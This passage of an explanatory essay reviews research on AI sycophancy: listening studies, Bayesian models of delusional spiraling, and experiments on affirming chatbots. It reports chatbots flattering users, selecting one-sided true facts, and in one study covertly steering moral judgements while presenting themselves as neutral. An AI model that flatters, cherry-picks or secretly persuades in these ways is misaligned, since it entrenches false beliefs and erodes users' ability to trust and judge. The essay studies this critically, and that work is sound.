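Having an audience seems to have had an effect beyond that of the task itself, perhaps by making the students feel committed to the role. Anyone who tries to sound outgoing will recall parties and conversations that fit, and may feel more outgoing for a while as a result. The students with private documents had to do this too, which helps to rule out recall alone as the explanation.

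Joseph Walther, Yuhua Liang and colleagues found in *The Effect of Feedback on Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Communication* (2011) that people's views of themselves shifted further toward how they had presented themselves when feedback confirmed that presentation. This finding looks the most relevant to AI companions. The assistant praised Dana for her "rare honesty", and she may begin to think of herself as someone who tells hard truths, even if she had previously thought of the message as a loss of temper.

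A conversation with an AI doesn't fit either of Gonzales and Hancock's conditions. Dana's friends can't read it, but unlike a private document, the AI replies. Whether her self-image shifts may depend on whether she sees the AI as someone who now knows her. The experiments also measured extraversion shortly after the task, so they don't show whether such shifts last or extend to values.

### Listening without taking sides

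The evidence so far suggests that when people tell their story to an audience, their views move further in the direction they were already going, or in the direction the audience prefers. Research on high-quality listening is more hopeful. This kind of listening involves paying attention, understanding what the speaker means, and holding a positive, non-judgemental intention towards the speaker. A good listener can accept a speaker's feelings without endorsing the speaker's claims.

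*I Am Aware of My Inconsistencies but Can Tolerate Them* (Itzchakov, Kluger and Castro, 2017) reports four laboratory experiments in which good listening made speakers' attitudes less extreme. Speakers also became more aware of their conflicting thoughts and were less troubled by them. The researchers think that good listening reduces social anxiety, so speakers are less busy defending their position and can notice its weak points.

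That might happen only among people who get along, so in *Listening to Understand*, Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues (2024) tested listeners who disagreed with the speaker. In three of their four experiments, students in Israel talked on Zoom for ten minutes with a trained listener who supposedly held the opposite view. The listeners never argued. In the high-quality condition, they kept eye contact, showed interest and summarised what the speaker had said to check that they had understood. In the moderate condition, they responded little and appeared distracted at least once.

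Two of the experiments measured how extreme people's attitudes were before and after the conversation, one on COVID-19 vaccination cards (195 people) and the other on a universal basic income (241 people). The table gives the average distance from the middle of the attitude scale, where 0 is the middle and 4 is either end.

| Topic | Listening | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination cards | High quality | 2.69 | 2.32 |
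| Vaccination cards | Moderate | 2.86 | 3.01 |
| Basic income | High quality | 2.02 | 1.71 |
| Basic income | Moderate | 2.12 | 2.23 |

Speakers with the better listener moved towards the middle, holding their positions a little less strongly, while the others didn't change significantly. The differences between the conditions were small, equivalent to a *d* of roughly 0.4 for vaccination cards and 0.3 for basic income. Listening had no significant effect on how favourable attitudes were on average, so it did not win people over to the listener's side.

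The effects on how speakers felt about the conversation were much larger. In the basic income experiment, speakers with the better listener reported far more self-insight, such as thinking more deeply about the topic (*d* = 1.22). They were also more inclined to believe they had changed the listener's mind (*d* = 0.51). The listener had said nothing to suggest this, so attentive listening can apparently come across as agreement.

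Audience tuning could explain some of the moderation in these two experiments. The speakers knew that the listener disagreed, so they may have softened what they said and then come to believe the softer version. A warm listener would give them more reason to soften it than a distracted one. But audience tuning doesn't explain all of the research, because according to Itzchakov and colleagues, speakers' attitudes also changed in their earlier studies, where listeners expressed no attitude towards the topic.

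Itzchakov, Navon and colleagues (2025) tested whether good listening helps across party lines. In three experiments reported in *Harmony in Political Discourse*, about 1,390 Americans remembered or imagined a political conversation with someone from the other side. Good listening made them feel considerably more open (*d* = 0.74) and slightly more willing to talk to such people again (*d* = 0.20).

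The researchers report that political attitudes did not change, but they measured how people felt about supporters of the other party, where the effect was close to zero (0.03). They did not measure views on policies before and after the conversation, so the result doesn't contradict the finding on basic income. The conversations also did not take place during the experiments. In the last experiment, participants watched a video of someone listening to a story unrelated to politics, then imagined a political conversation with a similar listener. It would be surprising if this made many people like the other party's supporters more.

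Listening in this research involves more than attention. The trained listeners on Zoom also summarised what they had heard and checked that they had understood it. A speaker who hears her own argument repeated back may notice that it sounds overstated, so these experiments don't show that attention alone moderates people's views. They also don't support pure validation, since a listener who only says "you're so right" isn't checking whether they have understood.

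### Comfort, venting and co-rumination

Someone might accept all of this and still say that Dana came to the assistant because she was miserable, and that feeling better is more urgent for her than holding moderate opinions. Researchers have separately studied whether talking makes people feel better.

Brad Bushman's *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002) provides evidence against the common advice that letting anger out gets rid of it. Bushman had 600 students write an essay, which another student supposedly criticised harshly. Some students then hit a punching bag while thinking about the critic, some hit it while thinking about getting fit, and others sat quietly. Those who thought about the critic ended up the angriest. The experiment did not test talking to a friend, which is not the same as hitting a bag.

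In *Beyond the Myth of Venting* (2012), Frédéric Nils and Bernard Rimé had people watch an upsetting film and then discuss it with a listener. Some listeners offered comfort and understanding, while others helped the speaker see the film differently. Comfort had social benefits, such as making people feel less alone, but only the conversations that encouraged rethinking reduced the film's emotional impact.

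This helps explain why so many people believe in venting. A comforting conversation is pleasant and brings people closer, so they may naturally conclude that it has resolved their distress. Dana may feel understood after her midnight conversation but be just as angry the next morning.

Watching an upsetting film is not much like quarrelling with a friend, but research on personal experiences has found similar results. In *When Chatting About Negative Experiences Helps—and When It Hurts* (2020), David Lee, Ethan Kross and colleagues studied people who discussed their own bad experiences in online chats. Those whose partners prompted them to reconsider what had happened felt better afterwards than those prompted to go over it again.

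Friends can also make a habit of what Amanda Rose called co-rumination, which means discussing the same problems again and again, speculating about them and dwelling on the bad feelings. Rose, Wendy Carlson and Erika Waller followed 813 schoolchildren for six months in *Prospective Associations of Co-Rumination With Friendship and Emotional Adjustment* (2007). Co-rumination predicted closer friendships for both girls and boys, but it predicted increased symptoms of depression and anxiety only for girls.

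The children chose how much to co-ruminate, so something else in their lives could have caused both the talking and the symptoms. Still, the combination is worrying because growing closer gives friends a reason to continue a habit that may be hurting one of them. An AI companion removes one limit on the habit, the friend's patience.

A friend can comfort someone and also help them rethink what happened. A person who feels attacked by the first question may not stay for the second. Nils and Rimé's results give no reason to withhold sympathy, but they suggest that sympathy alone provides only part of the help needed.

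### What to expect from an AI listener

Suppose an assistant asks Dana what Priya said when she cancelled, summarises the answer and offers no verdict. If people respond to such an assistant as they do to trained listeners, Dana's view of Priya should become slightly less extreme. She should also notice her conflicting feelings, for instance that she is furious with Priya for cancelling and also relieved not to have gone. An assistant that tells Dana she is right about Priya is more like Mike, and should leave her with a more consistently negative impression of Priya.

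The reply Dana actually got was both attentive and full of endorsement. These experiments can't predict which influence would be stronger. The effects are similar in size, but one was measured in attitudes to public policy and the other in snap judgements about job applicants, so subtracting one from the other makes no sense.

It is also unclear whether attention works the same way when it comes from a machine. Itzchakov and colleagues think that good listeners moderate speakers' attitudes by making speakers less anxious and more connected to the listener. Lucas and colleagues found that people who think they are talking to a computer are less afraid of disclosing things. An AI might therefore give them the benefits of a good listener from the start, or its patience might have little effect because it could never have rejected them.

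The saying-is-believing effect requires an audience whose opinion the speaker can tune a message to. Dana had no opinion to tune her first message to, because the assistant had not formed one of Priya. She has one once the assistant has called Priya unreliable, or once a saved memory brings back Dana's earlier complaints. Users may also assume an AI holds views it never expressed. In the hiring research by Goergen and colleagues, applicants tuned their self-descriptions to an AI because they assumed it valued analysis.

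Marketing could encourage this. According to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), messages that present language models as companions may strengthen people's belief that the models have mental capacities. However, someone could believe that without thinking that a model has a worthwhile opinion about Priya.

Trust would also matter. A user who suspects the AI would agree with anybody has a good reason to ignore its agreement, and the experiments on Michael and Armin suggest that a distrusted audience has little effect on memory. But agreement made people trust Mike more. Users might grow suspicious only after the AI endorses something they know to be false, which may never happen on a subject like Priya's motives.

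Nobody appears to have published a saying-is-believing experiment with an AI audience. The experiments with Mike come close, because Mike was a program, but the participants thought he was a person. Researchers could easily test this directly by telling some participants that Armin is an AI system that has formed a good or bad impression of Michael from his records, telling others that Armin is a student, and asking everyone how much they trust Armin. They would need more participants than the Cologne experiments had. If an AI audience had an effect of 0.4 instead of 1.2, they would need about 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. So far, researchers have used chatbots mainly to test the other prediction, that agreement makes attitudes more extreme.

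## Mathematical models of a listener that always agrees

Suppose Dana is 60% sure that Priya wronged her by inventing an excuse for the second cancellation. She asks a friend who knows them both, and he agrees. How much more confident this should make her depends on how likely he was to agree if she was wrong.

Suppose the friend would agree 80% of the time if Priya did invent the excuse and 30% of the time if she didn't. In 100 situations like this, Priya would have invented the excuse in 60, and the friend would agree in 48 of them. She would be innocent in the other 40, and he would agree in 12. He would agree 60 times in all, and Dana would be right in 48 of those, so after he agrees she should be 80% sure that Priya invented the excuse.

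This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × P(he agrees if she is right) / P(he agrees if she is wrong).

Dana's odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. The friend's agreement multiplies them by 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, which raises them to 4 to 1, or 80%. If two more equally reliable friends agree, her odds rise to about 28 to 1, or 97%. This calculation assumes that the friends judge independently. If all three have heard only Dana's version, the second and third add very little.

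A listener that agrees with everyone would agree 100% of the time whether or not Dana is right, so the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 60% however often she asks. The harm comes from mistaking this listener for the friend. If Dana did that, three chats in one evening would take her from 60% to 97% with no new information about Priya.

Dana could notice that something is wrong, because a conversation isn't good evidence if she can tell in advance that it will leave her surer. She can't tell this in advance with the friend. He would sometimes disagree, which should cut her confidence to 30%, and her average confidence over his two possible answers is still 60%.

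Most assistants fall between the two listeners. If one agreed with 95% of users who were right and 85% of users who were wrong, its agreement should raise Dana's confidence only to 63%, but a rare objection should lower her confidence to 33%.

A reply that only accepts Dana's feelings, such as "That sounds painful", is equally likely whether or not Priya lied, so it should leave Dana's confidence at 60%.

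### Evidence chosen to fit a hypothesis

Assistants usually offer reasons and examples as well as agreement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models what happens when those examples suit the user. The user in the model has a little evidence and several hypotheses that might explain it. She picks one, with probability equal to her degree of belief in it, and mentions it to a chatbot.

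An impartial chatbot ignores her choice and gives an example from the real world. After enough examples, she favours whichever of her hypotheses is closest to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot gives an example she would expect to see if the hypothesis she chose were true. She doesn't know this, so she updates her beliefs as if the example came from an impartial chatbot.

Batista and Griffiths prove that if *h* is any hypothesis and *d* is the chatbot's example, then

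average of P(h | d) = P(h).

The average is over all the hypotheses that users might mention and all the examples they might get in return, so users as a group get no nearer the truth. But each user grows surer of the hypothesis she mentioned, because she keeps receiving examples that suit it.

If 100 people in Dana's position each begin 60% sure that Priya lied, about 60 of them will mention that suspicion and 40 will mention an innocent explanation. After many exchanges, about 60 will be nearly certain that she lied and about 40 nearly certain that she didn't. Their average belief that she lied is still 60%, and it would be the same whatever Priya had done. This happens only because the users are mistaken about where the examples came from, not because they favour evidence that flatters them.

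### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested this with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. They asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a narrower guess, such as numbers that go up by two, is tempting. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, and received another sequence from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. The groups differed in how the chatbot chose its sequences.

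| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing (default GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the researchers told the chatbot to praise participants' thinking but gave it no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% found the rule.

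The large fall in confidence in the random group is a good sign, because it means people who had been wrong realized it when they saw a sequence such as 10-4-22, which rules out "goes up by two".

The evidence on confidence is strong, since people who saw sequences that fitted their guess became much surer than people who saw contradictory ones (*d* = 1.04), including among those who never found the rule. The evidence on discovery is weaker, since the difference between those two groups (8.4% against 14.1%) was not statistically significant. However, the random group found the rule clearly more often than the default chatbot group. More people dropped out of the random group, where 16% gave no final confidence rating compared with 2% of those who saw fitting sequences, but that is too few to explain a fivefold difference in discovery.

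Examples chosen to contradict the user's guess worked only about half as well as random ones. A chatbot that always contradicts the user still bases its examples on her guess, so she doesn't get a fair sample of the world. This suggests that an assistant should aim to be independent of the user's opinion rather than opposed to it.

It is less clear that the default chatbot was being sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that it may have treated a guess as a request to check it, and 8-10-12 is a reasonable reply to someone who wants to check "goes up by two". The puzzle also took only about five minutes and was unrelated to participants' lives. The researchers say that firm political or social opinions might be harder to shift, or that the effect on them might be stronger. They add that in creative work, going along with the user's idea is often right.

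### How a belief can spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, wanted to explain reports of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. Their model concerns one question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The user starts at 50%, and each round has four steps:

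1. The user states one of the answers, choosing each with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
2. The bot privately looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer and a 40% chance of pointing to the false one.
3. The bot replies. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it gives whichever reply most strengthens the view she just stated, even if it has to invent a fact. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
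4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the bot is impartial.

The bot supports whichever answer the user gave last, without favouring either one. But a user who leans towards the false answer will state it more often, get more support for it and lean further. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) found signs of such a loop in the chat logs of 19 people. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs better than one in which the chatbots only echoed the users.

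Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds. Each fact for an answer multiplies her odds on it by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, so reaching 99% takes 12 more facts for the false answer than for the true one. With an impartial bot, fewer than 1% of conversations spiral this way.

The researchers ran 10,000 simulated conversations at each of 11 sycophancy rates. Spirals were already significantly more common at a rate of 0.1. At a rate of 1, half the users spiralled, because the bot amplified whichever answer they had stated first. A bot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's view, caused fewer spirals at every rate above zero.

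### Truthful bots and warned users

A bot that is barred from inventing facts can still choose which true fact to report. If the user states the false answer, the bot can support her with a true fact unless both of its facts point to the true answer. It can therefore support her 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time, whereas an impartial bot would do so only 40% of the time. In the simulations, barring invented facts as a remedy made spirals rarer, but they still became more common as sycophancy rose.

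The bot has only two facts to choose from. With ten, it could find a true fact supporting the false answer more than 99% of the time, and the restriction to true facts would hardly matter. Dana's assistant could bring up both cancellations, never mention that Priya offered to reschedule, and still say only true things.

Another remedy is to warn the user. In this version, she knows how a sycophantic bot picks its replies but not how often the bot is sycophantic, and she estimates that rate as they talk. If the bot nearly always backs her, she notices and discounts its replies, and her belief stays near 50%. But at rates from 0.1 to 0.5, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot, because the bot was informative often enough to be worth listening to and she couldn't tell which replies to ignore.

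Combining the remedies did not eliminate the effect either. When the user was warned, the truthful bot was more dangerous than the one that could make things up, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect than falsehoods. Chandra and colleagues compare this to an economics result in which a prosecutor can win more convictions even from a judge who knows the prosecutor's exact strategy.

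But for a user who reasons perfectly, the warning removes most of the risk. When she has been warned and is 99% sure of something, she is wrong at most about once in 100 times. So, averaged over all the sycophancy rates she considers possible, she can reach 99% confidence in the false answer in no more than about 1% of conversations. Chandra and colleagues reasonably point out that a small risk spread over a billion users still harms many people.

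So a lot depends on whether real people discount agreement as the ideal user does. In the experiments that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who noticed a chatbot's flattery became more sceptical, while others accepted or even liked it.

### One question, one source and no friends

The simulated user discusses a single question for up to 100 rounds, hears from nobody else and can't check anything. Chandra and colleagues treat this user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist a sycophantic bot. That limit seems too low, because a real person can get bored, change the subject or ask a friend.

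Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, propose a model with a tipping point. The strength of the feedback is how much the bot echoes the user multiplied by how much she likes flattery. Her scepticism outweighs the feedback until it passes a threshold, after which her belief settles at one of two extremes, and a slight initial leaning can decide which. Strong and genuine outside evidence can bring her back from an extreme, although a bot that cherry-picks true facts is harder to counter. Unlike Chandra and colleagues' model, this one implies that a little sycophancy does no lasting harm. Neither model's main settings come from measurements of users, so the two models can't settle the disagreement.

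*Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, models people who talk to each other as well as to chatbots. In this model, a few well-informed people with many connections could correct a false belief across a whole network. But the model assumes that these people move steadily towards the truth and ignore everyone else. It shows how a correction could spread once somebody has it, but that correction is unlikely to reach Dana if she discusses her belief only with the assistant.

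*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is the best test of the assumptions. In the study, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger or how to divide savings between a bank account and shares. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding.

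The chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's study was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning. It still brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of 249 researchers surveyed expected such a chatbot to push them further apart. Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic raised the share of favourable considerations to 77% and removed most of the convergence, but people still did not end up further apart than those who had no chat.

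Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with a model in which the chatbot gives its honest estimate plus some flattery in the direction of the user's leaning, and users subtract the flattery they expect:

change in gap = w × [2 × (actual flattery − expected flattery) − original gap],

where *w* is the weight that users give to the advice. Imagine two people who are inclined to give a charity $20 and $80. The chatbot's honest estimate is $50, but it flatters each of them by $10 and suggests $40 and $60. If they expect this, both correct the figure to $50 and move towards it. If they expect no flattery, they take $40 and $60 at face value and still move closer together. They would move apart only if the flattery exceeded what they expected by more than $30.

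Participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than the others. This fits the idea that experience teaches people to discount flattery, but frequent users may simply trust AI more.

The optimistic result depends on the chatbot having something useful to add. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot normally received a description of the decision, and its general knowledge of probability or investing was relevant. Dana's assistant has only her account of Priya, so its honest estimate may mostly repeat her own opinion and do much less to correct it.

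### From beliefs to values

Using Bayes' rule to learn from a listener's agreement requires a claim that is true or false, and a listener who is more likely to agree in one case than in the other. "Priya invented an excuse" is true or false, but "loyalty matters more than honesty" may not be. Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts, and even if there are, nobody knows how often a given adviser gets them right. To count catastrophic spirals about loyalty, researchers would first have to decide which answer was false.

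Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference in convergence between moral and other decisions, or between subjective and objective ones. But the study measured choices rather than values. Someone no more generous than before might still send a stranger more money because the chatbot stressed that the experimenters would double it.

Convergence is also reassuring mainly when there is a right answer to converge on. The chatbot made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on the objective tasks. But if two people care about different things, a chatbot that moves both towards the middle may make them more alike without making either wiser.

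The models do apply to some beliefs that support values. Dana may believe that most people would have ended the friendship by now, or that she would still approve of her message after hearing Priya's side. Both beliefs could be wrong, and an assistant that always agrees could make her surer of them without giving her any evidence. She might then care less about being patient with friends, but none of the models includes that step. They also leave out habit and the pleasure of hearing approval, either of which might change what she values without changing any belief about Priya.

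## Experiments with a single conversation

Several research teams have tested these ideas, mostly by randomly assigning people to different chatbots for one short conversation and questioning them straight afterwards.

### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three single-conversation experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, had a short discussion with a GPT-4o chatbot, and gave both ratings again (described in Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*).

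The chatbot had four versions. One affirmed whatever the participant thought about gun control, and another questioned that view and raised other perspectives. A third had no special instructions. The fourth talked about owning dogs and cats, which shows how much ratings change when nobody discusses gun control. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

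Agreeing chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeing chatbots did the reverse. According to Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, the agreeing chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the disagreeing one lowered extremity by 2.28. On a scale from 0 to 100, the agreeing chatbot would move someone from 70 to 73 at most. That is a small change, but people have usually been hearing arguments about gun control for years, so one brief chat could hardly be expected to do much more.

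Rathje and colleagues had predicted that GPT-4o without special instructions would also make attitudes more extreme, but the increase was not statistically significant. Similarly, Conlon and Schwardmann found that their default chatbot favoured users' leanings but still brought their decisions closer together. The clearest result on politics therefore comes from chatbots that researchers had instructed to agree with users. An ordinary assistant may respond more carefully to a political topic such as gun control than to a personal one such as a quarrel between friends.

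Agreement also affected how people saw themselves. Most people think they are better than average at many things, and participants who had talked to an agreeing chatbot placed themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The conversations were about politics, so participants seem to have taken approval of their opinions as a compliment. Dana's assistant praised her directly, which might have a stronger effect, but nobody in these experiments discussed their own conduct.

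Participants preferred the agreeing chatbots and chose to talk to them. They also thought these chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased, although the researchers had given both a slant. Users who judge a chatbot's fairness by whether it agrees with them can't detect one that agrees with everyone.

### One-sided facts and the pleasure of approval

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and chatbots running on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, separated two things that agreeing chatbots usually do together. Some agreeing chatbots gave facts that supported the participant's view, and others said the view was right without giving facts. The researchers divided the disagreeing chatbots in the same way.

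People whose chatbot agreed with them ended up with more extreme attitudes than those whose chatbot disagreed, but only when the chatbot gave facts. Enjoyment depended mainly on validation, meaning being told that one's views are right. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts changed people's attitudes and that validation made the conversation pleasant.

If that is correct, removing the compliments but keeping the one-sided facts would make a chatbot duller without making it entrench opinions any less. A friendly chatbot that gave balanced facts could do less harm and still be nearly as enjoyable. The models in the previous section support this, since Chandra and colleagues found that a bot could mislead users by selecting among true facts.

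The experiment could have missed an effect of approval alone. In the results Iyer reports, the whole gap between agreeing and disagreeing chatbots was only about five points, and splitting people into more groups makes a gap of that size harder to detect. Masi and colleagues did find a small effect from a partner who agreed without giving reasons.

### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal advice, with several of the same researchers who developed *ELEPHANT*. Before testing any people, they gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Another language model sorted the replies, and the researchers calculated an endorsement rate for each model:

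endorsement rate = replies that affirm the user's action / all replies that clearly affirm it or clearly don't.

| Prompts | Number | Models' average | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | about 87% | 39% |
| Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements describing harmful actions | 6,560 | 47% | no comparison |

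In the best-known result, models affirmed users' actions more often than people did, by what appears to be 49 percentage points. The result is usually reported as "49% more often", which implies a smaller difference. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, for example, describes the models as "49 percent more likely" to affirm, which suggests a rate of about 58% where people's rate is 39%. But the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero, so a percentage increase over it can't be calculated.

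The endorsement rate for harmful actions leaves out replies that took no clear side, so the result is less alarming than it first looks. For the typical model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 replies took a clear side, and roughly a tenth of all replies openly affirmed the harmful action. A reply can also approve of something without saying so. One of the statements came from someone thinking of copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work, and helping with the layout would be a kind of approval. In an earlier version of the article, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say that their results held when they also counted implicit affirmation.

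### Is Reddit a fair standard?

The Reddit posts come from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a dispute and other users vote on whether the poster behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the vote had gone against the poster, and this selection set people's endorsement rate at zero.

This makes people look more severe than they are. If three in ten readers of each post had sided with the writer, the vote would still have gone against the writer every time, and the human rate would have been recorded as zero. A second group of readers would certainly not condemn all 2,000 writers unanimously.

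The 51% has a worse problem as a measure of flattery, because a model that decided every case by tossing a coin would also side with the writer about half the time. To tell flattery from poor judgement, one also needs to know how the models judge posts whose writers the forum cleared, or to give a model both sides of the same quarrel, as *ELEPHANT* did.

Shaoshuai Meng, a life scientist at Peking University, made a different objection in a July 2026 letter to *Science*. Meng argued that highly rated online comments may not resemble real social life, where people "are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

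Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that the right human comparison depends on the role people expect AI to play. They chose judges with no stake in the dispute because many users see AI as a source of neutral outside opinion, and their findings held when the judges were paid online workers. They accept that any single human standard is imperfect, and that nobody yet knows whether friends' judgments would be closer to the models'.

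This seems a good defence of using strangers, though it doesn't solve the problem with how the posts were selected. It also means that the same reply could be acceptable in one role and misleading in another. Dana knows how to take her sister's support when she wants someone on her side, but if she wants a neutral opinion and gets her sister's, she has been misled about what kind of evidence it is.

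### Imagined quarrels and real ones

The experiments on people are stronger evidence than the comparison with Reddit, and their main result doesn't depend on it. In two of the three experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from Reddit. They read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it, wrote a message to the other person, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair things, such as by apologising.

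The third experiment was closer to Dana's situation. Each of 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The agreeing chatbot affirmed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so the effect doesn't come from unusually frequent affirmation.

The table shows how ratings differed between people who got the affirming reply and people who got the disapproving one. The figures are from the version *Science* published on 26 March 2026, before a correction on 10 April.

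| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or machine-like replies | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were much smaller when people talked about their own lives than when they imagined a quarrel. One plausible reason is that someone imagining a quarrel knows only what is on the page and has no existing opinion of the other person. Those participants may also have been guessing how someone would feel after such a reply. The live chat is the best guide to ordinary use. Its margins of error imply a Cohen's *d* of roughly 0.6 for feeling in the right, which is a sizeable effect for one conversation, and a smaller effect of roughly 0.25 for willingness to repair.

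Three quarters of the people who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute, compared with half of those who had received affirmation. This analysis was exploratory, but writing an apology is closer to behaviour than giving a rating.

None of the groups received a neutral reply, so these experiments, like those with Mike, can't separate the effect of agreement from that of disagreement. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. An assistant that avoids giving Dana a verdict may therefore leave her thinking that it approves.

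### Tone, labels and trust

Whether the reply was warm and human-like or plain and machine-like made no significant difference to how people judged the dispute. An assistant could stop sounding like a friend and have the same effect if it kept telling Dana she was right. The result also gives some reason to hope that warmth alone does little harm.

It doesn't settle whether validating feelings is harmless, because a warm style is different from validation. For example, a reply can accept Dana's hurt in flat language, or endorse her message in friendly language. In their reply to Meng, the researchers agree that isolating the role of emotional validation matters for designing remedies. An experiment could isolate that role by adding a chatbot that accepts people's hurt without giving an opinion on who was at fault, as long as people didn't take its silence about fault as agreement.

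Telling people that a reply came from AI did not significantly change its effect on their judgements, although they trusted it less and rated its quality lower than when they thought a person had written the same words. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, users subtract the flattery they expect, so the effect should be weaker if people expect more flattery from AI than from a person, but perhaps these participants didn't. They often described the chatbot that agreed with them as fair or honest, and those who thought their adviser more objective were more strongly affected.

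According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), people rated the agreeing and disapproving chatbots as equally objective. But Rathje and colleagues' participants thought the disagreeing chatbots were highly biased, so criticizing a user over a private quarrel may damage a chatbot's credibility less than disagreeing about politics.

The wording of the replies may help explain why people didn't notice the flattery. The models rarely wrote that a user was right. When one user asked about having told a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed when they weren't, a model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The reply reads like analysis but hardly considers what the girlfriend might think.

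This omission was common in affirming replies, which were significantly less likely than disapproving ones to mention the other person's perspective. People might have become surer of themselves because the chatbot backed them, or because nothing reminded them that someone else was involved. The second explanation resembles Rathje and colleagues' finding about one-sided facts. Testing a chatbot that supported Dana but also suggested two or three reasons why Priya might have cancelled would help separate the two explanations, and such a chatbot would be easy to build.

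People liked the affirming replies more. In the live chat, they rated the affirming chatbot's replies about half a point higher for quality on the seven-point scale and were 0.61 points more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Cheng and colleagues call this dependence, which is too strong a word for an intention stated after one conversation. The finding is still a reason to worry about developers' incentives, because the chatbot that left people less willing to apologise was also the one they were more inclined to use again.

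### A chatbot told to change moral judgements

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* makes the boldest claim of these experiments. In it, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). The acts included a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler and a manager promoting a relative who performs badly.

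After rating each act, participants spoke to a chatbot for five minutes and read its replies on a screen. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and secretly tried to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the participant had given more than 5 and for strictness if they had given less. If the rating was exactly 5, it could argue for either. For the other four acts, a different chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them rated it a third time about two weeks later.

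| Average rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot discussed something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

This was directed persuasion. The chatbot always argued against the participant's own view and towards the middle of the scale. In that respect it did the opposite of validating, and was closer to Rathje and colleagues' disagreeing chatbot than to Dana's assistant. If the results hold, they show that people's moral judgements are open to influence, which is relevant to validation, but they don't show that agreement would change those judgements.

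The chatbot's instructions described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position". It asked about participants' reasons, restated them and ended each reply with a question, much as the trained listeners did in the listening experiments. But its questions all led participants in the same direction, so an assistant can ask many questions and still steer the user.

Participants rated the persuading chatbot no more convincing than the one that talked about pets, and liked the two about equally. Teng and colleagues infer that people were unaware of the influence. That is plausible, but asking participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have tested it more directly.

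### Regression to the mean

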